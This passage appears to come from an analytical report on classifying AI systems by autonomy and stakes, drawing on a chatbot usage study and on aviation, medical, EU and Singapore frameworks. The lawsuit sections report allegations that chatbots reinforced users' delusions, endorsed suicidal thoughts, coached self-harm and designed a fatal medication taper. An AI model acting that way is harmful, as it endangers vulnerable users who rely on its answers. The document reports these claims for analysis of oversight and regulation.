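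The shop could test whether the refund assistant's quality causes the clerks' trust. It could give half the clerks the usual assistant and the other half a version with more errors, using old claims so that no customer loses money. If both groups accept the same share of recommendations, the clerks' trust doesn't depend on the assistant's quality, so it is unwarranted even in the group with the good version, where it happens to do no harm.

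A classification could record the results of such a test instead of a "yes" for trust. For example, the entry might include the date, the version of the assistant, and the finding that clerks with one minute per claim accepted 30% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 10% of the right ones. Updating the entry after each upgrade or change in workload would be inconvenient, but a manager who cut the time to thirty seconds would know that the old figures no longer applied.

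## Are chatbots still the low-stakes case?

People usually treat chatbots as low-stakes because they only give answers, and a wrong answer should do little harm unless the user chooses to act on it. This reasoning assumes that people mostly bring minor matters to chatbots, and that their own judgment protects them well when the matter is serious. Partnership on AI's 2019 answers already cast some doubt on both assumptions, but they were two writers' opinions about much weaker products. There is now better evidence about what people use chatbots for, and courts are considering claims that conversation alone contributed to deaths.

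### What people bring to a chatbot

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, which Stanford University researchers published in November 2026, covers 249,834 conversations. Anthropic drew them at random from free and paid use of its chatbot site, Claude.ai, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions that Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, answered for each conversation using a language model. To protect users' privacy, Clio gave the researchers only grouped results, so they never saw the conversations.

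The model rated the stakes of each task on three criteria: how hard the outcome would be to undo (irreversibility), how far the work reaches beyond the user (external visibility), and how much damage a wrong result would do (impact). It then assigned the task to one of four tiers.

| Tier | Meaning | Example | Share of assessable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, fully reversible, minimal impact | Personal notes | 20% |
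| Operational | Internal work with moderate stakes | A draft presentation for a team | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is difficult to undo, or could be costly internally | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High-stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | A contract that creates legal liability | 12% |

More than half of these conversations were therefore in the top two tiers. But the percentages leave out the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess, such as casual chat. Of all conversations, about 37% were in the top two tiers and about 8% were high-stakes. The bar for "consequential" is also fairly low. The clerk's reply about a torn coat would probably qualify, because it goes to a customer. Even so, 8% is a large share of high-stakes work for a supposedly low-stakes use of AI.

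The researchers also averaged the tiers, numbered 0 to 3, for each subject. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, at 2.14, and about 24% of those conversations were high-stakes. Software development averaged 1.37. Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged only 1.19, slightly below creative writing.

The low score for health probably reflects the criteria more than health itself. The criteria suit work that one person delivers to another. A private question about medicine has no outside audience, so it rates low on visibility, and the model's instructions excluded "pure Q&A with no deliverable" from the tiers. A patient who asks how quickly she can stop taking a drug might not count as having a task. Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, before sharing the results. The study is good evidence that people bring serious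 work to chatbots, but it may well undercount conversations that involve personal danger.

### Who leads, and who checks

The study gives some support to the second assumption. On the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much a task needs a person, 72% of conversations were at the level where the person leads and the AI assists. The AI did all or most of the work in only 18.2%.

Those shares depended on the task. The AI did most of the work in 58.7% of conversations about making slide decks and 53.3% of those about converting documents, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Within nearly every kind of task, though, conversations covered the whole scale. One user might make a single request for a slide deck and accept the result, while another dictates every slide. The researchers conclude that users decide in each conversation how much control to keep, so knowing the task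 isn't enough to classify the collaboration.

A high rating for human agency isn't very reassuring in the medical case. The patient leads in that she describes her symptoms and decides what to do, but she is asking because she doesn't know the answer, and the rating doesn't measure whether she can tell good advice from bad.

People generally took more care when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest, and the share of users who accepted the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. In every tier, users most often reworked the output substantially, and the share who did so rose from 46% on ephemeral tasks to 60% on consequential ones.

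This pattern partly reversed at the top tier. Reworking fell to 52%, while the share of users who mainly asked for explanations, without changing anything, rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, the researchers describe users examining the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Both readings fit the figures. Someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be checking it, or may not know enough to judge it. The experiments on explanations give some reason for worry, because explanations often made people readier to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. But the data cover only the conversation, so they can't distinguish a user who took the contract to a lawyer the next day from one who signed it.

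The study only uses conversations from one company's consumer chat service, whose users may not resemble other companies' customers. It excludes Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A model assigned every label, and the researchers expect some to be wrong. Most importantly for this question, the tiers describe what could go wrong rather than what actually happened.

### Harm from conversation alone

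A chatbot's words can cost someone money, as the tribunal found in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada. The lawsuits over deaths make much more serious claims, but these are still allegations.

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused his death.

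Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It has since chosen a buyer for its app at $24.7 million, according to The News International (2026). State regulators are resisting the sale, and a court hearing is due in December. The company had also struggled to earn money, so the bankruptcy isn't evidence that the chatbots caused any deaths.

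OpenAI faces many more suits. In August 2025 the family of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleged that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The day the suit was filed, OpenAI said it hoped to improve its safeguards, including by making emergency services easier to reach.

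That case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is now one of twelve that a California court has coordinated in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The motion to coordinate the cases listed five wrongful deaths. Three of those who died were adults, the oldest aged 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The proceedings are at an early stage, and in August 2026 the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

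In October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, following Florida's in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Because that charge concerns OpenAI's promises, the states may not have to prove what caused any one death. Private plaintiffs filed more suits the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Other companies face similar claims. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

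Causation will be hard to establish in many of these cases. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so heavy use before a death doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed to it. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. But a company can share the fault for a death without being its only cause, as it did when the Florida jury divided the blame between Tesla and a driver.

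The user is supposed to be the fallback who notices a bad answer and rejects it. If the plaintiffs are right, this assumption fails because someone whose delusions the chatbot has reinforced for weeks cannot be expected to do that. The user's situation is quite similar to that of a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road, except that the user may be too absorbed in the chatbot's answers to judge them.

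The risk may also extend beyond the user. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the allegation is true, a chatbot, like a car, can endanger people who never chose to use it.

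### Rules for companion chatbots

Legislators have acted without waiting for verdicts. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires safety protocols as well as disclosure, such as referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis hotline (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. They also regulate design, including features meant to keep people engaged (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

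California added further protections for children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's new law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including encouraging self-harm. LaCasse reports that providers will have to use several methods to check users' ages.

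These laws classify chatbots by their relationship with the user and, for the strictest duties, by the user's age. Autonomy hardly matters, since a companion chatbot that can only talk gets strict rules, while most of the state laws exempt a shop's chatbot even if it pays refunds by itself. Giving autonomy so little weight seems right for the harm in question. The emphasis on minors is harder to justify from the lawsuits, because three of the five people whose deaths appear in the California motion were adults.

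### Stakes and autonomy on separate axes

Because a system's autonomy doesn't determine its stakes, either can be high without the other.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | A chatbot suggests wording for a birthday card | A chatbot advises a patient on reducing her medication |
| **High autonomy** | An agent converts a folder of files and keeps the originals | An agent pays suppliers without approval |

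The medication example comes from a real lawsuit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another suit, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Both claims could be true even if the chatbot only wrote text.

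The stakes of an arrangement can change while its autonomy stays the same. If the agent that converts files starts deleting the originals, it has no more autonomy than before, but a conversion error may now be permanent. If a user who has been discussing birthday cards with a chatbot asks about her pills, that one message moves her from the top left of the table to the top right.

In the Stanford data, people gave the AI the most control over tasks like slide decks and document conversion, where mistakes are easy to fix, and very little over medical guidance. That is sensible, but it means autonomy is a poor measure of stakes. A company that reviewed only its most autonomous systems would check document conversion but miss medical guidance.

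Autonomy still affects risk. If the patient has to act on the advice herself, she or her pharmacist has time to catch a mistake, whereas a supplier payment may go out before anyone sees it. Low autonomy helps only if someone uses the chance to check.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple rule is to check an answer when the probability of an error times the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of the check, provided that the check would catch the error:

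*p* × *L* > *c*

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Task | Chance of error (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss | Cost of check (*c*) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a file, keeping the original | 10% | $2 | $0.20 | $1 | No |
| Find out whether an $80 coat is returnable | 5% | $80 | $4 | $1 | Yes |
| Plan how to reduce a medicine | 1% | $20,000 in hospital costs | $200 | $15 | Yes |

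The chatbot is most reliable on the task that most needs checking. For the medicine, a $15 check is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below 0.075% ($15 ÷ $20,000), so even 99.9% accuracy wouldn't justify skipping it.

Few checks catch every error, so the expected loss should be multiplied by *d*, the probability that the check finds the error in time. Suppose a pharmacist would catch 90% of dangerous schedules. Asking the pharmacist then saves an expected $180 for $15. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure might catch 5%, which saves an expected $10 for almost nothing. Both checks pass the test, but the second leaves $190 of the $200 expected loss. It may also make the user feel that she has checked the schedule, which could be worse than knowing that she hasn't. The cost of a check should also include the value of any good advice the user rejects because of it.

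The user rarely knows *p*. The Stanford study offers a rough indication, since the model identified invented facts as the source of trouble in about 4% of conversations. But the study could count only errors apparent from the transcript, and the dangerous errors are the ones nobody notices. To apply the rule, the user must also assign a value to the loss, which is reasonable when the loss is a coat but much less reasonable when someone could die.

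The calculation can be very different for the company. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm. Most users would see no reason to check for something so unlikely, and the few in danger may be the least able to check. A company with ten million conversations a week would expect 100 cases of serious harm a week. An automatic check at one cent per conversation would cost $100,000 a week and, if it caught half of the cases, would prevent 50 at $2,000 each, not counting the cost of false alarms. This is a good argument for making providers responsible for crisis safeguards instead of relying on a warning to users.

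### The same window with new tools

A chatbot's maker can also change its place in the table by connecting it to another system. Suppose the online shop improves its returns chatbot in stages but keeps the same chat window.

| What the chatbot can use | What a mistake could do | Last good chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the conversation | Mislead the customer about the policy | Before she acts on the answer |
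| Order records | Reveal another customer's address | Before the reply appears |
| Payments, with a clerk's approval | Refund the wrong amount | When the clerk reviews the request |
| Payments, without approval | The same, perhaps hundreds of times | Before release, or through a limit on payments |

At the first stage, the customer can check the policy before posting the coat. By the last stage, reading the chat carefully makes little difference, because the payment may already have gone through. Unless the shop can reverse the payment, the rule's *d* is close to zero for any check she makes afterwards. The shop therefore has to move its checks earlier, for example by capping refunds at $20. The cap keeps the stakes fairly low despite the chatbot's high autonomy, and without it the chatbot belongs in the bottom right of the table.

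General-purpose chatbots are changing in the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, inside ChatGPT. Users tap the same icon whether they want a recipe or an agent that will work by itself. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight states' lawsuits already address both harmful conversations and the danger of agents committing computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

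The Stanford study found that people mostly lead, but it excluded products like these agents, so the finding may not apply to them. A user who has learned from years of chatting that nothing happens until she acts may keep expecting this when it is no longer true. To correct that expectation, the interface should show her which tool the chatbot is about to use and whether she can undo the result.

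## How do regulators and professions use such classes?

In aviation, medicine and law, a system's class can determine what evidence its manufacturer has to produce, how a doctor reports a service for payment, or which legal duties a company has. People therefore have good reason to care how a system is classified, and sometimes an incentive to misclassify it.

### Aviation levels and the pilot's authority

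The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two sublevels. Its March 2024 concept paper starts from Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions and adds a test of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Sorting incoming information |
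| 1B. Assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A. Cooperation | Acts under the person's direction | Full | Landing automatically |
| 2B. Collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A. Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, but a person can override it for safety | Limited, after an alert | A drone in a fleet with one operator |
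| 3B. Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Any operation without a person |

In *cooperation*, the system helps the pilot achieve her own goal and follows a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance. For example, an automatic landing system may decide to continue when it reaches the height at which someone has to decide whether to land. The pilot can check that decision and abandon the landing, so she keeps full authority.

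In *collaboration*, the pilot and the system share a goal and a picture of the situation, and can redistribute tasks as the situation changes. During a descent, the system might manage the speed while the pilot controls the plane's angle in the air. She leaves the throttles alone, and the system adjusts the thrust without needing her approval each time. She therefore has only partial authority, but must still be able to intervene in anything the system does.

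The distinction between cooperation and collaboration depends on several properties that needn't occur together. A system that redistributes tasks in real time but waits for the pilot to approve every decision would be collaborative in one respect and cooperative in another. EASA also holds the pilot accountable throughout Level 2, even at 2B. Under the HAVEit rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, this is fair only if the pilot has enough time and information to intervene.

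The applicant, usually a manufacturer, assigns the level and must justify it. If several levels apply, the whole AI-based system takes the highest and keeps it throughout a flight, whereas a car can change driving levels during a single trip. EASA fixes the level because it helps determine which of the concept paper's objectives the applicant must meet.

Applicants who are in doubt must assume the higher level. They may need this rule often, because the concept paper is inconsistent about automatic action. For example, a pilot might accept a suggested radio frequency, and the system then tunes the radio. In one passage, automatic action belongs at Level 2A even when the person makes the decision. Under a note elsewhere, automatic action is allowed at Level 1 and is irrelevant to the classification.

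EASA considers the assurance level of aircraft software as well as its level of autonomy. Assurance levels run from A (where a failure could be catastrophic) downwards, and EASA will initially refuse machine learning at the two most critical levels. It could therefore reject a display that only informs the pilot but approve a more autonomous system with a less critical job.

These levels are still guidance. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages. EASA (2026) then released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which covers Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) listed both documents as proposals and didn't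 mention a second notice. EASA can already refer to the concept paper in individual certification projects.

### Medical software and who interprets

The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI mainly so that doctors can report what it does. The AMA maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to bill for their services. *CPT Appendix S* sorts software by its output and the role of that output in care.

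*Assistive* software provides relevant data without deriving a new measure or drawing a conclusion. It might mark a spot on a scan as suspicious for a doctor to interpret. *Augmentative* software derives a new measure, such as a risk score, by doing more than adding or averaging the inputs, but leaves the conclusion to the doctor. *Autonomous* software interprets the data itself and establishes a diagnosis or recommends a treatment.

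The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, a doctor has to accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, she gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless she intervenes.

The AMA calls software autonomous if it interprets data by itself, so the term includes software that can't treat anyone without a doctor's decision. EASA's levels concern authority over decisions and actions. A system that recommends one course of action could therefore be classed as autonomous in an AMA billing code but as assistance under EASA's levels.

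Applicants for a new code use the categories to describe their software, and the AMA's editorial panel decides whether to accept it. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021. Insurers can use the categories when they decide what to cover, though most codes start as temporary ones for collecting data. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers were unsure about the boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative software.

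### A prescription from A1 to A3

Billing categories don't show clearly when a recommendation becomes an action. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels to make this clearer. Each level applies to a combination of task and action in a particular workflow, so recommending a dose and sending the prescription can have different levels even in one product. The level depends mainly on whether the system can carry out the action and whether a person must authorise each case.

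Suppose software calculates a patient's risk from her blood pressure readings, and the result indicates that her drug dose should increase from 5 to 10 milligrams. The table classifies the possible next steps under both medical schemes.

| What the system does | What the doctor does | Liu and Liu's level | Likely AMA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the readings and a guideline | Decides on the dose and prescribes it | A0, informational support | Assistive |
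| Recommends 10 milligrams | Writes the prescription if she agrees | A1, advisory support | Autonomous, Level I |
| Prepares the prescription, ready to send | Reviews it and releases it | A2, human-confirmed execution | Autonomous, Level I |
| Sends it after two hours unless she objects | May cancel it | A3, bounded delegated action | Autonomous, Level II |
| Keeps adjusting the dose for months | Reviews the results | A4, adaptive autonomous management | Autonomous, Level III |

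The system moves from A1 to A2 when it prepares something that the doctor can carry out with a click. At A1, she writes the prescription herself, so she goes through the patient's name, the drug and the dose, and has a chance to notice a mistake at each step. At A2, the recommended dose is the same, but any mistake reaches her in a prescription that already looks finished.

A system is at A2 rather than A3 only if someone gives explicit, informed authorisation for each case. A doctor's standing permission to renew prescriptions for all her stable patients doesn't meet this test, and neither does treating two hours of silence as approval. A click after two seconds is harder to classify because it is explicit and applies to one patient but can hardly be informed. A system that the hospital calls A2 may therefore be working at A3 in practice.

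Liu and Liu propose that a system's level determine what a hospital must document. An "automation scope of practice", modelled on the rules for what a health professional may do, would record the system's permissions and conditions. A safety case would then support those permissions with evidence from the place where the system is used. If the conditions are no longer met, the hospital should restrict the system, for example by requiring a doctor's approval again when the software loses access to blood test results.

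They also say that A3 isn't a goal, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. Their paper is a viewpoint that illustrates the levels with existing systems and invented scenarios, and they don't claim to show that delegated action is safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* agrees with the general approach, arguing that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action.

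### The EU AI Act classifies by use

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use and risk, so a system can move from A1 to A3 without changing class under the Act. The Act prohibits some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure from some others, and leaves the rest unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

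A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product already subject to safety law, such as a lift, or because its use is on a list that includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services. If the shop uses software to rank applicants for a clerk's job, the software is high-risk even though a manager makes the decision. The returns chatbot can pay refunds without supervision and still fall outside the high-risk class.

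The provider, usually the company that develops the system, makes the initial classification. It can decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. Software that converts applications to a common format might qualify for this exception. The provider must document its reasons, and the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A system's class can therefore depend partly on how much it influences a decision, even though the Act has no autonomy levels.

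Autonomy also matters once a system is in the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems for human oversight that suits the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, know when to disregard or override it, and be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on that output. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

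The AI Act requires the provider to make the human overseer aware of automation bias, but the overseer's employer sets her workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The amending law came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

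The delay was partly due to the standards bodies missing two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay doesn't address the main problem, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The extra time may still help, since a company can't easily show that its oversight is adequate until there is an agreed way to measure it.

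### Singapore and the OECD include autonomy

Singapore's framework for AI agents is a best-practice guide, so it has no legal deadlines, as CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains. The current version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's *action-space*, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to act. It also adapts Feng and colleagues' user roles into four degrees of human involvement.

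These properties feed into a risk assessment that does not assign an overall level. Autonomy and task complexity count towards the likelihood of an error. The scope of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and the agent's access to sensitive data count towards the impact. An organisation uses the result to decide whether an agent is suitable, what limits it needs and which steps require a person's approval.

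The guide includes an example from Dayos, a software company that scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and how feasible human review was. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

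Dayos therefore sensibly gives the agent more autonomy where mistakes matter less, but its scoring shows that reversibility is hard to judge. It treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back the next day, but it can't undo any copying of confidential files in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm that the agent solved the problem wouldn't catch the mistake, because the user would be the impostor.

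The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote a broader framework for policymakers. OECD (2022) includes "action autonomy" among its criteria, defined by how autonomous a system's actions are and what role people play. Other criteria include the users, sector, data and model. Applying the criteria produces a profile for comparing systems but doesn't create any duties.

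In a worked example, OECD (2022) rates GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, low on autonomy because a person has to act on its text. The profile lists medical advice among the possible uses but puts "none" for critical functions. That may have been reasonable for the product as a whole, but it would poorly describe the case of a patient asking it how to reduce her medication.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Main test | Who assigns the class | What follows |
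|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's levels | An AI-based system in aviation | Who decides and acts, and the person's authority | The applicant, with reasons | Which objectives apply, together with criticality |
| AMA's categories | Software output in a medical service | Whether it derives measures or interprets them | Applicants propose; the editorial panel decides | The wording of a billing code |
| Liu and Liu's gradient | A task and action in a workflow | Power to execute, and authorisation of each case | No official body, as it is a proposal | Proposed permissions, evidence and controls |
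| EU AI Act | An AI system for an intended use | Use and risk | Initially the provider | Prohibition, strict requirements, disclosure or nothing |
| IMDA's framework | An agent in a particular use | Likelihood and impact of harm | The organisation using it | Recommended limits and approvals |
| OECD's framework | An AI system in its context | A profile on many criteria | Policymakers and other users | No duties |

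### Should duties follow autonomy, use or consequence?

The best argument for classifying by autonomy is that autonomy determines which safeguards can work. A person who approves every action needs good information and enough time, while an agent that acts alone needs limits that software enforces, because nobody will be there to refuse a bad action. A company also knows how much autonomy it has given an agent before customers find new uses for the agent.

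In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, applies this argument to six proposed levels. A business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent, which needs approval for each action, and review it once a year. A Level 4 agent, which people only monitor for anomalies, would need an executive's authorisation and perhaps weekly reviews. Managers who wanted to give an agent more autonomy would have to convince more senior people.

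Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and his bottom level shows why. He describes the risk there as minimal, but the level includes every chatbot that only provides information, which is the kind of system involved in the lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice.

Classifying systems by use has the advantage of reflecting the position of the person affected. A rejected job applicant is no better off because a manager clicked the button, especially if the manager nearly always follows the software's ranking. A list of uses also lets a company check in advance whether a law applies. But trivial and serious tasks can fall under the same heading, and a general-purpose chatbot can move between headings in a single conversation.

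The argument for classifying systems by consequence is that safety rules are meant to prevent harm, so the strictest ones should apply where harm would be worst. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation that helps someone decide whether to join a trial. The two tools may have the same autonomy, but a mistake in the explanation could undermine the participant's consent. However, someone has to predict the harm, often the company that wants to use the system. Even an honest company can overlook the worst outcome, as the password example shows.

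These arguments conflict less if regulators use each property to make a different decision. A system's use could determine whether a law applies, the consequences of failure could determine how much evidence the law requires, and autonomy could determine which controls the system needs. EASA's scheme is already close to this, since it regulates AI in aviation, limits it by criticality and adjusts the requirements by level. This would be harder to do in a general law, because people in aviation have a century of experience in judging how bad a failure would be, and people assessing hiring tools do not.

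### The incentive to choose a lower class

When a higher class means more work, a company can gain by claiming a lower one. Suppose meeting the requirements for a high-risk system would cost a provider €400,000, and the fine for deliberately mislabelling it would be €2 million. If the provider cared only about money and ignored lawsuits and its reputation, it would mislabel the system whenever the chance of a fine was below 20% (€400,000 ÷ €2 million). This invented example shows that a large fine does little to deter mislabelling if regulators rarely check.

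A company can usually get a more favourable class for its system without lying. It can keep a prescribing system nominally at A2 by adding an approval button that staff have no time to use. It can say that a tool for assessing loan applications only helps prepare for an employee's decision. EASA proposes that aviation tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This rule is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to exaggerate how thorough the verification is.

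Companies can also have an incentive to claim a higher class. Someone who wants a new billing code may prefer to call a product augmentative, because output in that category counts as clinically meaningful and distinct from the input. More autonomy also often sounds better in advertising. Tesla, for example, sold a Level 2 feature under the name Autopilot. When a company applies for a lower class, a regulator could compare the application with the company's advertisements.

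EASA's rules guard against the simplest ways to understate a system's level. The highest level among its functions counts, so a manufacturer can't hide one highly autonomous function behind several modest ones. It also can't use doubt as an excuse for a lower level. However, a useful extra function may raise the requirements for the whole system, so a manufacturer may leave it out or present it as a separate system. The EU AI Act relies more on checks afterwards, with fines for providers that misclassify a system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

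Another defence is to examine how people use their authority. IMDA recommends monitoring how often they override an agent and how long they take to respond. If a doctor releases 300 prepared prescriptions in a day, spends about three seconds on each and never changes one, her hospital has good reason to doubt that the system is at A2. Three seconds isn't long enough for her to tell whether a draft needs changing, even if all the drafts happen to be excellent.

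## Do raters agree, and do the classes predict anything?

A hospital might class its prescribing software as A2 because a doctor releases each prescription, while an inspector classes it as A3 because the doctor hardly reads them. The class then depends partly on who assigned it. Even if the two agree, the class is useful only if it helps predict something, such as how people will behave or how well they will cope when the system fails.

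### Measuring agreement

Suppose two employees of the online shop separately classify 100 tasks that its agents do. Each task is at either level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user approves consequential actions, or level 5, where the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.

| | Second employee: level 4 | Second employee: level 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First employee: level 4** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
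| **First employee: level 5** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 tasks, which sounds good. But each of them chose level 4 for 80 tasks, so they would often have agreed even without looking. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance:

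κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

By chance, both employees would choose level 4 for 64% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and level 5 for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is well below 0.6, the value above which the guide treats kappa as generally acceptable; it treats values above 0.8 as strong. If each employee had used the two levels equally often, the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.6.

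Kappa in this form treats all disagreements equally, so confusing level 4 with level 5 counts the same as confusing level 1 with level 5. Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can give small disagreements less weight. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it to check agreement between raters who scored reports on AI models. Pairs of volunteers gave the same score to 333 of 390 items and differed by more than one point on only 15. Alpha was 0.75 for reports from a model's release and 0.83 for later ones.

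*Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), which classifies the interfaces of systems in language-processing competitions, checked rater agreement thoroughly. A second person independently labelled 179 of the 593 systems, and the researchers calculated agreement before the two raters settled their differences. Kappa averaged at least 0.85 in each of the five fields, but it was lower for rare labels, and an average can hide this. An autonomy scale could have the same problem, because raters might agree about hundreds of ordinary chatbots but not about the few systems that act without supervision.

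Raters can also agree perfectly and still be wrong because they share a misconception, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, points out. For example, annotators might agree on which students are engaged but all overlook the quiet ones. If both of the shop's employees assume that someone reads a request before approving it, they will agree on level 4 every time, even for a clerk who has stopped reading.

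### Frameworks without agreement figures

Most of the frameworks that divide work between people and AI seem to have no published figures on rater agreement. These include Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, SAE International's driving levels, Partnership on AI's question set, Feng and colleagues' levels for agents, ExxonMobil's pair of scales and EASA's aviation levels. For the driving levels, this is partly by design, because the manufacturer assigns the level and nobody measures it.

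Liu and Liu write that the worked examples for their medical levels don't establish reliability. They call for independent evaluation of whether people agree on the classes and how much work the scheme creates.

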